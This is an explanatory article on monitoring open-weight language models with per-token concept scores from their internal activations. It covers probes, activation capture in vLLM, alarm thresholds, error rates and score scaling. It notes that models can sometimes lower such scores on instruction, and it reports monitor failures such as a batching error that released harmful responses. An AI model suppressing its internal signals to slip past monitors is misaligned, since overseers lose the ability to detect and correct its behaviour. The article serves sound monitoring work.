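# Per-token concept scores as a monitoring signal for open-weight language models: calibration, thresholds and false alarms

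## What a per-token concept score is and what a monitor does with it

A per-token concept score measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as a medication dose or an insult, is present in a language model's internal state at one token of text. Monitoring software computes the score from vectors the model already produces as it generates text. Whoever runs the model can then use the scores to flag an answer, stop it partway through or send it to a person for review.

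The technique grew out of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models. Researchers fitted small classifiers, called probes, to a frozen model's internal vectors to learn where different information was represented. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the step from that diagnostic use to safety monitoring and links it to the compute that probes save by reusing the model's own computation. The usual alternative has another language model process the full output text. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes against misuse in its user-facing Gemini, and that Anthropic has used production traffic to evaluate cascades that send only suspicious requests on to the probes that need more compute.

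Users can compute such a score for an open-weight model because they can download its parameters. Google and Anthropic do not release the parameters of Gemini and Claude, so nobody outside the two companies can compute the score for those models.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of fixed length, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the token's own position and from earlier ones, and the feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for the token at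 position $i$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ the output of attention and $f_i^{l}$ the output of the feed-forward block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any layer it equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far, so a single reading halfway up the stack can pick up the work of many earlier components. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and starts again with the text one token longer.

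An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open-weight model, it has 4,096 entries. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "400" reflects the text up to and including "400". It can reflect a following "mg" or "meters" only as a prediction. Schmitt-Ulms likewise notes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that an activation is valid only in the context of the tokens before it.

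The model computes the activation at "400" only after it has picked "400", while it is choosing the next token. A service that streams each token as soon as the model picks it will therefore show "400" to the reader before the monitor can score it.

### Reading activations from an open-weight model

Most open-weight models are written in PyTorch, a software library that represents a network as nested modules. PyTorch lets the user attach a hook to a module. A hook is a function that runs each time the module finishes and receives its output. It can copy or score the activation during the same forward pass that produces the next token. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives a short code example that attaches a hook to layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and saves the last token's vector.

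Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that ordinary hooks can read only what enters or leaves a module, and that Hugging Face's standard generation tools return only a subset of the internals. These limits hardly matter for a concept score, because a hook can read a layer's output, but speed is a much bigger concern. Operators with many users run their models on a serving engine, such as the popular open-source vLLM. The engine gets part of its speed by recording the GPU's operations once and replaying them without running any Python. Python hooks don't run during the replay, so the Llama example turns recording off, which makes it slower.

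vLLM itself now exposes activations, within bounds. Since version 0.18.0 it can save them at layers the user selects, one file per request. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* lists the intended uses as training draft models (small models that speed up a large one), distillation and offline analysis. Monitoring is not on the list, and the design shows it. The first version saved activations for the prompt only. The documentation that vLLM published for release 0.22.0 still has no option for generated tokens; the development version adds one and leaves it off by default. The file's location arrives with the finished response, so an operator could hold an answer back, read the file and then decide, but could not stop the answer halfway. The files are also big. Schmitt-Ulms works out 268 MB for 8,000 tokens at four layers of Qwen3-8B, whereas a concept score leaves one number per token.

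Two plug-ins capture activations from chosen layers. IBM's vLLM-Hook reads the layers and token positions from a configuration file, and an "analyzer" then turns the saved activations into a score or a verdict. The current version, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), runs the capture inside the recorded GPU operations by default and works for live serving as well as offline. The plug-in can also alter activations during generation. It only works on models with open weights, according to IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*. vLLM-Lens, which Alan Cooney developed and a UK government repository hosts, takes the list of layers as an argument of each request and returns the activations with the response, according to the *vLLM-lens* package page.

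Ko, Fang and colleagues also write that vLLM does not support access to important internal states, which is too broad. A table in *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) lists the native engine as supporting access to hidden states, its term for the layer outputs that a concept score needs, but not to attention. Their timing figures are a better argument for monitoring internal states. On an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, a run took 1.060 seconds with no detection, 1.072 seconds with an internal check for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the input), and 1.153 seconds when a second pass through the same model did the checking. The internal check used attention patterns rather than a concept score, and the figures come from one demonstration by the tool's makers.

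*VERS* (2026) documents that vLLM keeps the residual stream as two tensors, so a hook has to add them to get the full stream. The Llama example keeps only the first item when a layer returns several. If those items are the two parts of the stream, the code drops one of them without an error message, and the operator gets scores from a kind of vector that the probe was not trained on.

Batching can also cause a monitor to match scores to the wrong request. The engine processes many users' requests at once, stacks their tokens into one tensor and reorders the rows as requests come and go, so the last row may belong to any of them. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of their system that tie each score to its own request and clear old scores when a new request arrives. With ordinary batching, the system then released 878 responses to HarmBench,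 a set of harmful requests, that it otherwise refused under the same policy, even though the probes were as good as before. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the capture tools leave the operator to decide what the captured numbers mean and to make the output wait for that decision.

### From activation to alarm

Suppose a clinic runs an open-weight model that answers patients' questions, and wants every answer that gives a medication dose to go to a nurse before the patient sees it. The clinic and its numbers are invented.

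The model writes: "Adults can take 400 mg every six hours." At each token, a probe or a concept vector (a direction in activation space that goes with the concept) turns the activation into a raw score, which has no upper or lower bound. A scaling function maps the raw score onto a fixed range, here 0 to 1. Four of the tokens come out like this:

| Token | take | 400 | mg | every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
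| Raw score | −3.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Scaled score | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Next, an aggregation rule combines the token scores into one score for the answer. If the clinic takes the highest, the answer scores 0.90, which is above the clinic's threshold of 0.80 and raises an alarm. The gate, which is the action that follows an alarm, holds the answer and puts it in the nurse's queue. If the clinic had averaged the four scores instead, the answer would have scored 0.57 and the patient would have read the dose with no nurse involved, even though the model, probe and threshold were the same. For this reason, Gao (2026) insists in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold together, and that a good result for the score alone does not show that the combination works.

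Gates differ in what they do and when. Zhang and colleagues hold the whole response until generation ends, so that a refusal can discard all of it. Their rules can run either once, after a fixed number of generated tokens such as 64, or after every token. The single check takes less compute, but it would miss a dose that the clinic's model first mentions at token 90. It also never runs on answers shorter than 64 tokens, such as "400 mg every six hours", so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to release them. A gate can also change the output instead of blocking it. Blum and colleagues give the example of a program that compares the activation at layer 12 with a condition vector and, if the similarity passes a threshold, adds a "refusal" vector at layers 15 to 23 in the same forward pass.

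The clinic must also choose its alarm unit, the amount of output that can raise at most one alarm. A nurse reads whole answers, so the clinic's unit is the response, and five high-scoring tokens in one answer count as one alarm. For a model that works through a long task with tools, the unit might be the whole task. An error rate is hard to interpret without its unit, because the same monitor has different error rates per token and per response.

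### Measuring a monitor's errors

Once the threshold is set, every response falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains the concept and whether it raises an alarm. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of responses with the concept that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of responses without the concept that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that come from responses with the concept. TPR and FPR are each calculated from only one kind of response, so they don't change when the concept becomes more or less common, as long as the responses within each kind stay the same. Precision does change, because it is calculated from both kinds.

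Lowering the threshold catches more doses and raises more false alarms. Plot TPR against FPR for every possible threshold and the result is the ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). The operator works at one point on that curve, the operating point. Researchers often report the area under the whole curve instead, AUROC, which has a handy meaning: it is the chance that a random response with the concept scores higher than a random response without it. With $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the two scores, and ties counting half, Gao writes it as

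$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

In a small example, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6 for two answers that contain a dose, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for three harmless answers that don't. Matching each dose answer with each harmless one gives six pairs. The dose answer scores higher in five of them, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.8 catches one of the two dose answers with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 catches both but wrongly flags one of the three harmless answers. AUROC is 0.83 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

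Dividing all five scores by ten doesn't change their order, so AUROC is still 0.83 and the monitor ranks answers as well as before. But no score reaches a threshold of 0.8 any more, so the monitor flags nothing. And if 0.9 was a calibrated probability, meaning that about 90% of answers with that score contain a dose, the new score of 0.09 is far too low. Ranking texts well, giving true probabilities and keeping to a promised false-alarm rate are separate properties, and each needs its own evidence. For example, Gao reports a real monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

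### When the concept is rare

The clinic's model writes 100,000 responses, of which 100 contain a dose. The monitor has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a dose | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No dose | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,069 | 98,931 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,069 alarms, 70 are true, a precision of about 6.5%, so the nurse opens about fifteen answers for each one that contains a dose. Another 30 answers with doses still reach patients without review. Overall accuracy doesn't show the problem, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of responses, compared with 99.0% for this one.

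The cause is arithmetic, not a defect in the probe. With $\pi$ for the base rate, the share of responses that contain the concept,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

When $\pi$ is 0.1%, harmless responses outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so the 1% of harmless responses that the monitor flags far outnumber the 70% of dose-containing responses that it catches. If doses appear in 1% of responses, the same monitor has a precision of about 41%. On a test set where half the texts contain a dose, its precision is almost 99%. A developer who measures precision on such a balanced set and quotes it to the clinic has calculated it correctly, but the figure is useless to the nurse.

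How bad 6.5% is depends on what the gate does after an alarm. If it only sends the answer to a slower and better automatic check, the clinic runs that check on about 1% of its traffic, which may be worthwhile. If it blocks the answer outright, it withholds harmless answers from 999 patients. For half of the alarms to be true at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,400 harmless answers.

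## How the raw score is read from the activations

In the clinic example, the probe turned the activation at "mg" into a raw score of 2.2. Most ways of computing a raw score use a dot product, which multiplies the activation entry by entry with a second vector of the same length and adds up the products. The methods differ mainly in where the second vector comes from. This choice affects how much labelled text the operator needs and which unrelated features of a text raise the score.

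### Concept vectors

The simplest method takes two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. The operator runs the model on both, saves one activation per text at a chosen layer, and subtracts the mean of the second set from the mean of the first:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in -} h_i, \qquad s_c(h) = \langle h, v_c \rangle$$

Here $v_c$ is the concept vector, often called a difference-of-means vector, and $s_c(h)$ is the raw score of a token with activation $h$. A variant in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) needs no labelled texts. For the concept of bread, it takes the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation when each of 99 unrelated words replaces "bread".

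They then scale the concept vector to length one, written $\hat{v}_c$, which splits the score into two factors:

$$\langle h, \hat{v}_c \rangle = \lVert h \rVert \cos(h, v_c)$$

The cosine depends only on the activation's direction, while the dot product also grows with its length. For the concept direction (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. If the activation doubles to (6, 8), the dot product becomes 6 and the cosine stays at 0.6. Neither score is always the right choice, and one can indicate that a concept is present when the other does not.

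The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. If the texts with doses also contain more digits, the vector points partly towards digits, and the monitor will give phone numbers a high score. Some entries of the activation can also outweigh the rest. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few outlier dimensions often dominate the raw activation space without contributing to the model's predictions. That paper measures the progress of a model's reasoning, but the same entries go into any dot product with the activation.

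### Logistic-regression probes

A logistic-regression probe also computes a dot product, and adds a constant:

$$s(h) = \langle w, h \rangle + b$$

The probe's raw score is its logit. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until texts with the concept tend to get positive logits and texts without it tend to get negative ones. The probe can therefore give little weight to an entry of the activation vector that varies a lot for unrelated reasons, which a difference of means can't do. Training requires labelled examples of both kinds of text, and their quality matters more than the formula.

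Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, wanted probes for concepts that a text implies without naming: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new texts from each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. A separate prompted classifier relabelled every text, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose two labels differed, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

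On Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe reached 91% accuracy at layer 15. Accuracy fell to about 50% when Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels or randomised the input tokens, so the probe does depend on real information in the activations. That information may not be about ambition, though, because averaging a text's embeddings before any transformer layer already gave 87%. This averaging is close to counting words, so vocabulary is enough to classify most short texts like these correctly. The researchers also warn that one generator with one prompt wrote both the training and the test texts, so the accuracy may not carry over to other writing.

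### Recursive Feature Machines

Both methods so far assume that one direction separates the texts. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) starts from a predictor that can learn curved boundaries, then extracts directions from it. The work appeared in *Science* in February 2026, as MIT News reported, but the formulas and figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

Their predictor, a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), compares a new activation $z$ with every training activation $x$. The comparison uses a matrix $M$ that sets how much each direction counts:

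$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\right)$$

The constant $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At the start $M$ is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The algorithm then repeats two steps. It fits a predictor $\hat{f}$ that gives each training text its label as a weighted sum of these similarities. Then it replaces $M$ with the average gradient outer product:

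$$M \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \hat{f}(x_i)\, \nabla \hat{f}(x_i)^\top$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the prediction most. Directions with large gradients on many texts get more weight in the next round. After the last round, the concept vector $c$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, which is the direction with the most influence on the prediction. The raw score is again a dot product, $\langle h, c \rangle$. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the operator needs labelled texts to determine which sign indicates that the concept is present.

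Beaglehole and colleagues compute the dot products at every layer, join them into one list, and train a second predictor on that list. They report needing as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept.

Their results use the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR as $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR} / (\text{precision} + \text{TPR})$. The gain from RFMs over simpler probes was uneven. On HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and correct answers, RFMs at both stages scored 0.939 with Llama-3.1-8B, and logistic regression at both stages scored 0.934. On FAVA, another hallucination set, RFMs scored 0.652, logistic regression 0.355 and linear regression 0.620. On ToxicChat, a set of toxic prompts, the RFM scored 0.566 and linear regression 0.648 using only the best layer. Combining layers helped linear regression too, raising its F1 from 0.617 to 0.711 on HaluEval's general subset.

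The combined detector needs activations from every layer, whereas an ordinary probe needs them from only one. It learns from one label per prompt, using the activations at the prompt's last token. The F1 figures therefore measure how well it classifies whole texts, and an operator who wants to score every token would have to test per-token accuracy separately.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very long list:

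$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0,\ \langle e_j, h \rangle + b_j)$$

This is the standard form, though some versions learn the cut-off instead of fixing it at zero. Each $d_j$ is a direction, or feature, and $a_j$ is its strength at the token. If feature 4,211 happens to be strong on medication doses, $a_{4211}$ can serve as the raw score for that concept.

Training an autoencoder doesn't let the operator choose the concepts, and someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually with another language model. There may be no feature for doses, or several that each cover some of them. Abdelwahab and colleagues prefer probes for this reason, and because each autoencoder needs more than a billion training examples and every model needs a new autoencoder. Because feature scores are cut off at zero, a real dose can also score exactly 0. No positive threshold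 would catch it, and a threshold of 0 would flag everything.

### Reading through the vocabulary

At the end of every forward pass, the model multiplies its last activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one logit per possible next token. An operator can apply the same matrix to an activation from a middle layer and read off the logit of a chosen word:

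$$s_w(h) = \langle r_w, N(h) \rangle$$

where $r_w$ is the word's row in $W_U$ and $N$ is the model's final normalisation step. Researchers call this the logit lens. It needs no training data at all.

Using a row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to score a concept requires a word that stands for the concept. The row for "mg" will help detect a dose in "400 mg" but not in "two tablets", and no single word appears whenever a text implies ambition. The matrix is also fitted to the last layer's activations, so scores from early layers can be meaningless. The score also leans towards what the model is about to write, which isn't always the topic of the current passage. Jiang and colleagues instead use $W_U$ to measure the size of a change $v$ in the final activation as $\lVert W_U v \rVert$, which weights each direction by how much it changes the logits. This gives less weight to the outlier dimensions,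 but it would also give less weight to anything the model represents but isn't about to write.

Kowalski and colleagues tested a newer readout, the Jacobian lens, on 13 models told to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. In nine of the models, the concept was among the lens's top ten results in 76% to 99% of trials. Whether a concept appears in the top ten can serve as a yes-or-no signal, but a continuous score gives a monitor more choice in where to set the threshold.

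### A model with concepts built in

All these methods add a score to a model whose developer never planned for one. The company Guide Labs instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, that has to route its predictions through named concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 "known" concepts, for which it had training labels, about 100,000 "discovered" ones that it learned by itself, and a residual for whatever is left. With $\hat{k}$, $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$ for the three parts, the logit of word $w$ is

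$$\langle r_w, \hat{k} \rangle + \langle r_w, \hat{u} \rangle + \langle r_w, \varepsilon \rangle$$

Because the last step is linear, the logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts. An operator can read how much each concept added to a prediction without training a probe.

Guide Labs, which made the model, claims that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, and that the model detects known concepts in held-out text with an AUROC of 96.2%. The 84% includes both known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from the labelled concepts that a monitor would use. The AUROC doesn't give a false-positive rate.

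*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes the automated pipeline that produced the labels. It cut documents into chunks, tagged them, and trained an annotator model to label the rest of the corpus. On the same page, Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". The operator also has to switch to Steerling-8B, which averages 51.6 on Guide Labs' own seven benchmarks, against 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B, which had about 16 times the training compute. The released version is a base model, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, which probably rules it out for the clinic for now.

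### Labels for texts, scores for tokens

A monitor has to score single tokens, but Steerling's labels apply to chunks and most probe datasets label whole texts. "Adults can take 400 mg every six hours" gets the label "dose", even though the token "Adults" is not part of a dose. If a developer gives every token the label of its text, most of the positive tokens will be mislabeled, and the probe will partly learn to detect the text around a dose. If the developer instead trains on one activation per text, such as the last token's or the mean, the monitor will have to score individual mid-sentence tokens, which the probe was not trained on.

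Abdelwahab and colleagues compared two ways of reading the score, using 50 generated stories for each concept. Each story had 32 sentences, and the concept appeared only in the two that joined its three paragraphs. They ran the probes on every word, using either the activation at the word's last token or the mean of all activations up to that point. With the last-token activation, the average ambition score rose above 0.5 in the two ambitious sentences and fell below it elsewhere. With the running mean, this pattern disappeared because two sentences hardly change an average taken across about thirty.

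The mean did better than the last token at most layers on the short training texts, so a developer who used those texts to choose between the two methods would have chosen the mean, which fails on long texts.

The curve is weaker evidence for the last-token version than it appears, because the researchers averaged the scores over 50 stories and smoothed them over ten words. This hides how far a single token's score can stray in a single story. Scores varied more at the start of each sentence, where the meaning is still unclear. This variation affects any monitor that raises an alarm based on one token's score.

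### Only the highest scores are reliable

Measuring how far individual tokens stray requires token-level labels. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels for texts and for images, whose tokens are small patches. It defines an in-concept token as one that annotators labelled as part of the concept, such as a word in a passage that expresses joy. Out-of-concept tokens come only from samples that don't contain the concept anywhere, because attention may carry information about joy from a joyful phrase to a neutral word next to it.

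The restriction suits a monitor that flags whole responses, because the neutral neighbouring tokens belong to responses that should be flagged anyway. But it makes highlighting the exact words look easier than it is.

Goldberg and colleagues scored each token by the dot product of its activation with a concept vector, then compared in-concept tokens with out-of-concept tokens, which came from concept-free images, at each layer. The two groups' scores overlapped almost completely in the early layers and separated only partly in the middle layers. On OpenSurfaces, a set of images with labelled materials and surfaces, at most about 40% of in-concept tokens scored above the 98th percentile of out-of-concept tokens. The paper describes most in-concept tokens as largely indistinguishable from the rest. That is a little strong, since a token at the 90th percentile is still some evidence of the concept,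 but no single threshold can separate the groups.

But the in-concept scores had a long upper tail. A small share of tokens scored far above the scores common in concept-free samples, and most samples with the concept had at least one such token. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators. In most samples, they make up less than a fifth of the in-concept tokens, according to the group's blog, DebugML.

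To explain the tail, the paper analyses an attention head that both looks for a concept and writes the same concept back. In the simplest case, with no interference from the rest of the network, the score of token $i$ changes from one layer to the next by

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\gamma\, s_i s_j)$$

where $\gamma$ is how strongly the head attends along the concept direction and $\lambda$ how strongly it writes. Tokens that already score high attend mostly to other high scorers, so they receive the largest additions.

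If eight of ten tokens have a score of 0, one has 1 and one has 3, then with $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ the scores after one layer are about 0.20, 1.37 and 3.93. The gap between the bottom and middle scores grows by 17%, and the gap between the middle and top scores by 28%. The paper proves that this happens whenever the scores, weighted by attention, are skewed upwards. After many layers the effect fades, because the high-scoring tokens all attend to the same extreme token and receive nearly the same addition. Real models apparently stop before that point.

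Goldberg and colleagues report that removing such heads shrank the gap between the tail and the rest more than removing random heads did, which is evidence that these heads matter. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain where the initial skew comes from. The equation also lets tokens attend to later ones, which they can't do in a model that generates text.

The practical test counted a sample as containing the concept if any token's score reached the tail. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, averaged over the concepts in each dataset. The best competing method was the mean in some cases, a single vector for the whole sample in others, and asking the model directly in one.

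| Dataset | Last token | Mean of tokens | Best competing method | High tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The paper's headline gain of 14 points comes from COCO, an image dataset. On text, the gain over the best alternative was 9 to 12 points, which is still large for a change that needs no new probe. But an F1 of 0.45 on GoEmotions, whose concepts are emotions, is poor in absolute terms.

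Detection also depended on the share of the tail used. For most concepts, it was best when only the top 5% to 10% of in-concept tokens passed the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include more in-concept tokens made the results worse because it also let in too many tokens from concept-free samples. A fixed setting of 10% beat the best competing method on seven of eight datasets. Results for SAE features, however, hardly changed with the share of the tail, perhaps because SAE training already forces most scores to zero.

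An operator still needs labelled examples to find where the tail begins, and the best cut-off differs between concepts. Goldberg and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise F1, so their results don't show what false-positive rate an operator would get. The models were also reading finished samples rather than writing answers.

### What counts as present

A high score, even one far out in the tail, shows that something close to the concept vector is active, but not why. The clinic wants to hold an answer if its model writes "Take 400 mg", but not if it writes "I can't recommend a dose" or "The 400 mg you mentioned is a question for your pharmacist". All three answers are about doses, so a vector built by contrasting texts about doses with texts about other things may well score all three high.

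Abdelwahab and colleagues describe their probes as detecting what a model is "thinking" about, but their stories have the same ambiguity. When a character in a story is ambitious, the ambition score goes up because the model has read about ambition, even though the model is no more ambitious than before. The test can't separate reading about ambition from being ambitious, because the model only read the stories and never acted on them.

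Kowalski and colleagues come closer to separating presence from intent. They asked models to copy a neutral sentence word for word and told them either to think about a concept, such as bread, or not to think about it. A third prompt didn't mention the concept. The copied sentence was the same each time, so any difference in the score came from inside the model.

The results for Gemma 3 27B were averaged over 50 sentences and ten concepts. When the model was told not to think about a concept, the cosine in the later layers stayed higher than for prompts that never mentioned it. Naming the concept was enough to raise the cosine, even in an instruction to avoid it. The activation vectors were also shorter than for prompts without the concept, which brought the dot product back towards its baseline. An operator using the cosine could therefore detect the concept while another, using the dot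 product with the same concept vector, would see a much weaker signal.

Across 20 models, the trace was strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the". The highest-scoring token may therefore be a comma, which gives a reviewer little idea of what set off the alarm. Kowalski and colleagues also showed that a model can sometimes lower such scores when instructed to, so a low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

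The operator can narrow the meaning of "present" by choosing the training texts carefully. In the ambition pair, Sarah wants something else but doesn't deny being ambitious, so the pair doesn't train the probe on denials. For the clinic, the texts without the concept should include refusals to give a dose, answers that repeat a dose the patient mentioned, and warnings that no dose is safe. A probe trained on that contrast might learn to detect "gives a dose" instead of "is about doses". The clinic can only find out whether the model's activations separate the two cleanly by testing the probe on new answers of each kind.

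## Putting the score on a fixed range

The clinic used the sigmoid function to map its raw scores onto a range from 0 to 1, which turned the 2.2 at "mg" into 0.90. A different mapping would have given the same activation a different score, sometimes a very different one. Suppose a probe gives a token a raw score of 6.5, and its scores on neutral text (ordinary text without the concept) have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

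| Mapping | Scaled score | What the number means | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over 0 to 10 | 0.65 | The score lies 65% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one | Two bounds |
| Percentile, assuming a normal curve | 0.9987 | 99.87% of neutral tokens score lower | Neutral tokens |
| Plain sigmoid | 0.9985 | The probe's own estimate of the chance that the concept is present | Nothing beyond the probe's training data |
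| Platt scaling | 0.50 | Half of the tokens with this score contain the concept | Labelled tokens with and without the concept |

With a threshold of 0.80, the token triggers an alarm with the percentile and the plain sigmoid, but not with min-max or Platt scaling. The percentile and sigmoid values are close only by coincidence. If the neutral mean were 5.0 instead of 2.0, the percentile would drop to 0.84, while the sigmoid would stay at 0.9985.

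### Distance from neutral text

Centring subtracts the neutral mean $\mu_0$ from the raw score $s$. A z-score also divides by the neutral standard deviation $\sigma_0$:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\sigma_0} = \frac{6.5 - 2.0}{1.5} = 3$$

To compute a z-score, the operator needs neutral text but no labelled examples of the concept. A z-score has no upper or lower limit, so operators usually then convert it to a fixed range.

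The result depends heavily on what the operator counts as neutral. *LLM Concept Probe Dashboard*, a publicly available monitoring tool, computes a z-score and then subtracts the probe's mean z-score on 100 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. This mean ranges from −0.256 for mathematics to 2.826 for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). A z-score of 3 therefore becomes 3.26 for mathematics and 0.17 for jailbreak attempts.

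According to the tool's documentation, the jailbreak correction is large because WildChat contains adversarial prompts. If so, some of the "neutral" conversations contain the concept, and the correction removes part of the signal the probe should detect. The developer reports that alarms on the prompt "Tell me about water" fell from six to one after the correction. But subtracting any positive number from the scores will reduce alarms, and the documentation doesn't include the number of real cases missed after the correction.

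The dashboard also trains its probes on activations averaged over a whole conversation and then applies them to single tokens. Averages vary much less than single tokens do, so if the standard deviation comes from conversation averages, ordinary tokens can get z-scores of 3 or more.

The open-source tool *saklas* centres the activation instead of the score. It subtracts a mean activation, computed for each layer from 45 neutral prompts, and then takes a weighted cosine similarity with the concept vector. For a dot product, the order makes no difference:

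$$\langle h - \mu, v \rangle = \langle h, v \rangle - \langle \mu, v \rangle$$

Centring makes a big difference to a cosine because it changes the length of the activation. For example, if the neutral mean is (10, 0), the activation is (11, 1) and the concept direction is (0, 1), the cosine is 0.09 without centring and 0.71 with it. Most of the original activation was a component that all texts share, which lowered its cosine with the concept direction. A cosine has a fixed range, from −1 to 1, but it is not a probability.

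Both tools are examples of what developers do. Neither comes with an independent test of whether its scaling improves monitoring.

### Min-max scaling and percentiles

Min-max scaling sets a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$, and clips whatever falls outside them:

$$x = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-a}{b-a}\right)\right)$$

The bounds can come from the lowest and highest scores in a reference set, but one odd token can distort the whole scale. If a single reference token scores 100, the upper bound rises from 10 to 100, and a score of 6.5 maps to 0.065 instead of 0.65. Tighter bounds avoid this but clip more scores, and every score above the upper bound becomes exactly 1. Clipping removes the differences among the highest scores, where Goldberg and colleagues found the most reliable evidence of a concept.

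*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) scales each prompt separately for its coloured heatmaps. At a given layer, the prompt's lowest-scoring token becomes 0 and its highest-scoring token becomes 1. This works well for showing which words in a prompt stand out, but a monitor can't use it because the highest-scoring token gets a 1 even in a harmless text. Raw scores of −3.1, −2.9 and −2.5 would become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the last token would raise an alarm at any threshold. The software would also have to wait for the end of the text to find the lowest and highest scores.

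A percentile rank compares the token with many neutral tokens:

$$\hat F_0(s) = \frac{\text{number of neutral tokens scoring at most } s}{\text{number of neutral tokens}}$$

If 99.87% of neutral tokens score below 6.5, a threshold of 6.5 flags about 0.13% of neutral tokens. An operator can therefore choose an acceptable false-alarm rate per token and read off the matching threshold.

The 0.9987 is correct only if neutral scores follow a normal curve, and they may not. If 1% of neutral tokens score above 6.5, the true percentile is 0.99 and the monitor raises about seven times as many false alarms as the formula predicts. Estimating the percentile by counting real tokens avoids the assumption but requires a lot of text, since even under a normal curve only one or two in 1,000 neutral tokens would score above 6.5.

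The percentile also leaves out the tokens that contain the concept. A score that is higher than 99.87% of neutral tokens' scores can be strong or weak evidence of the concept, depending on how many concept tokens score that high.

### From a score to a probability

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

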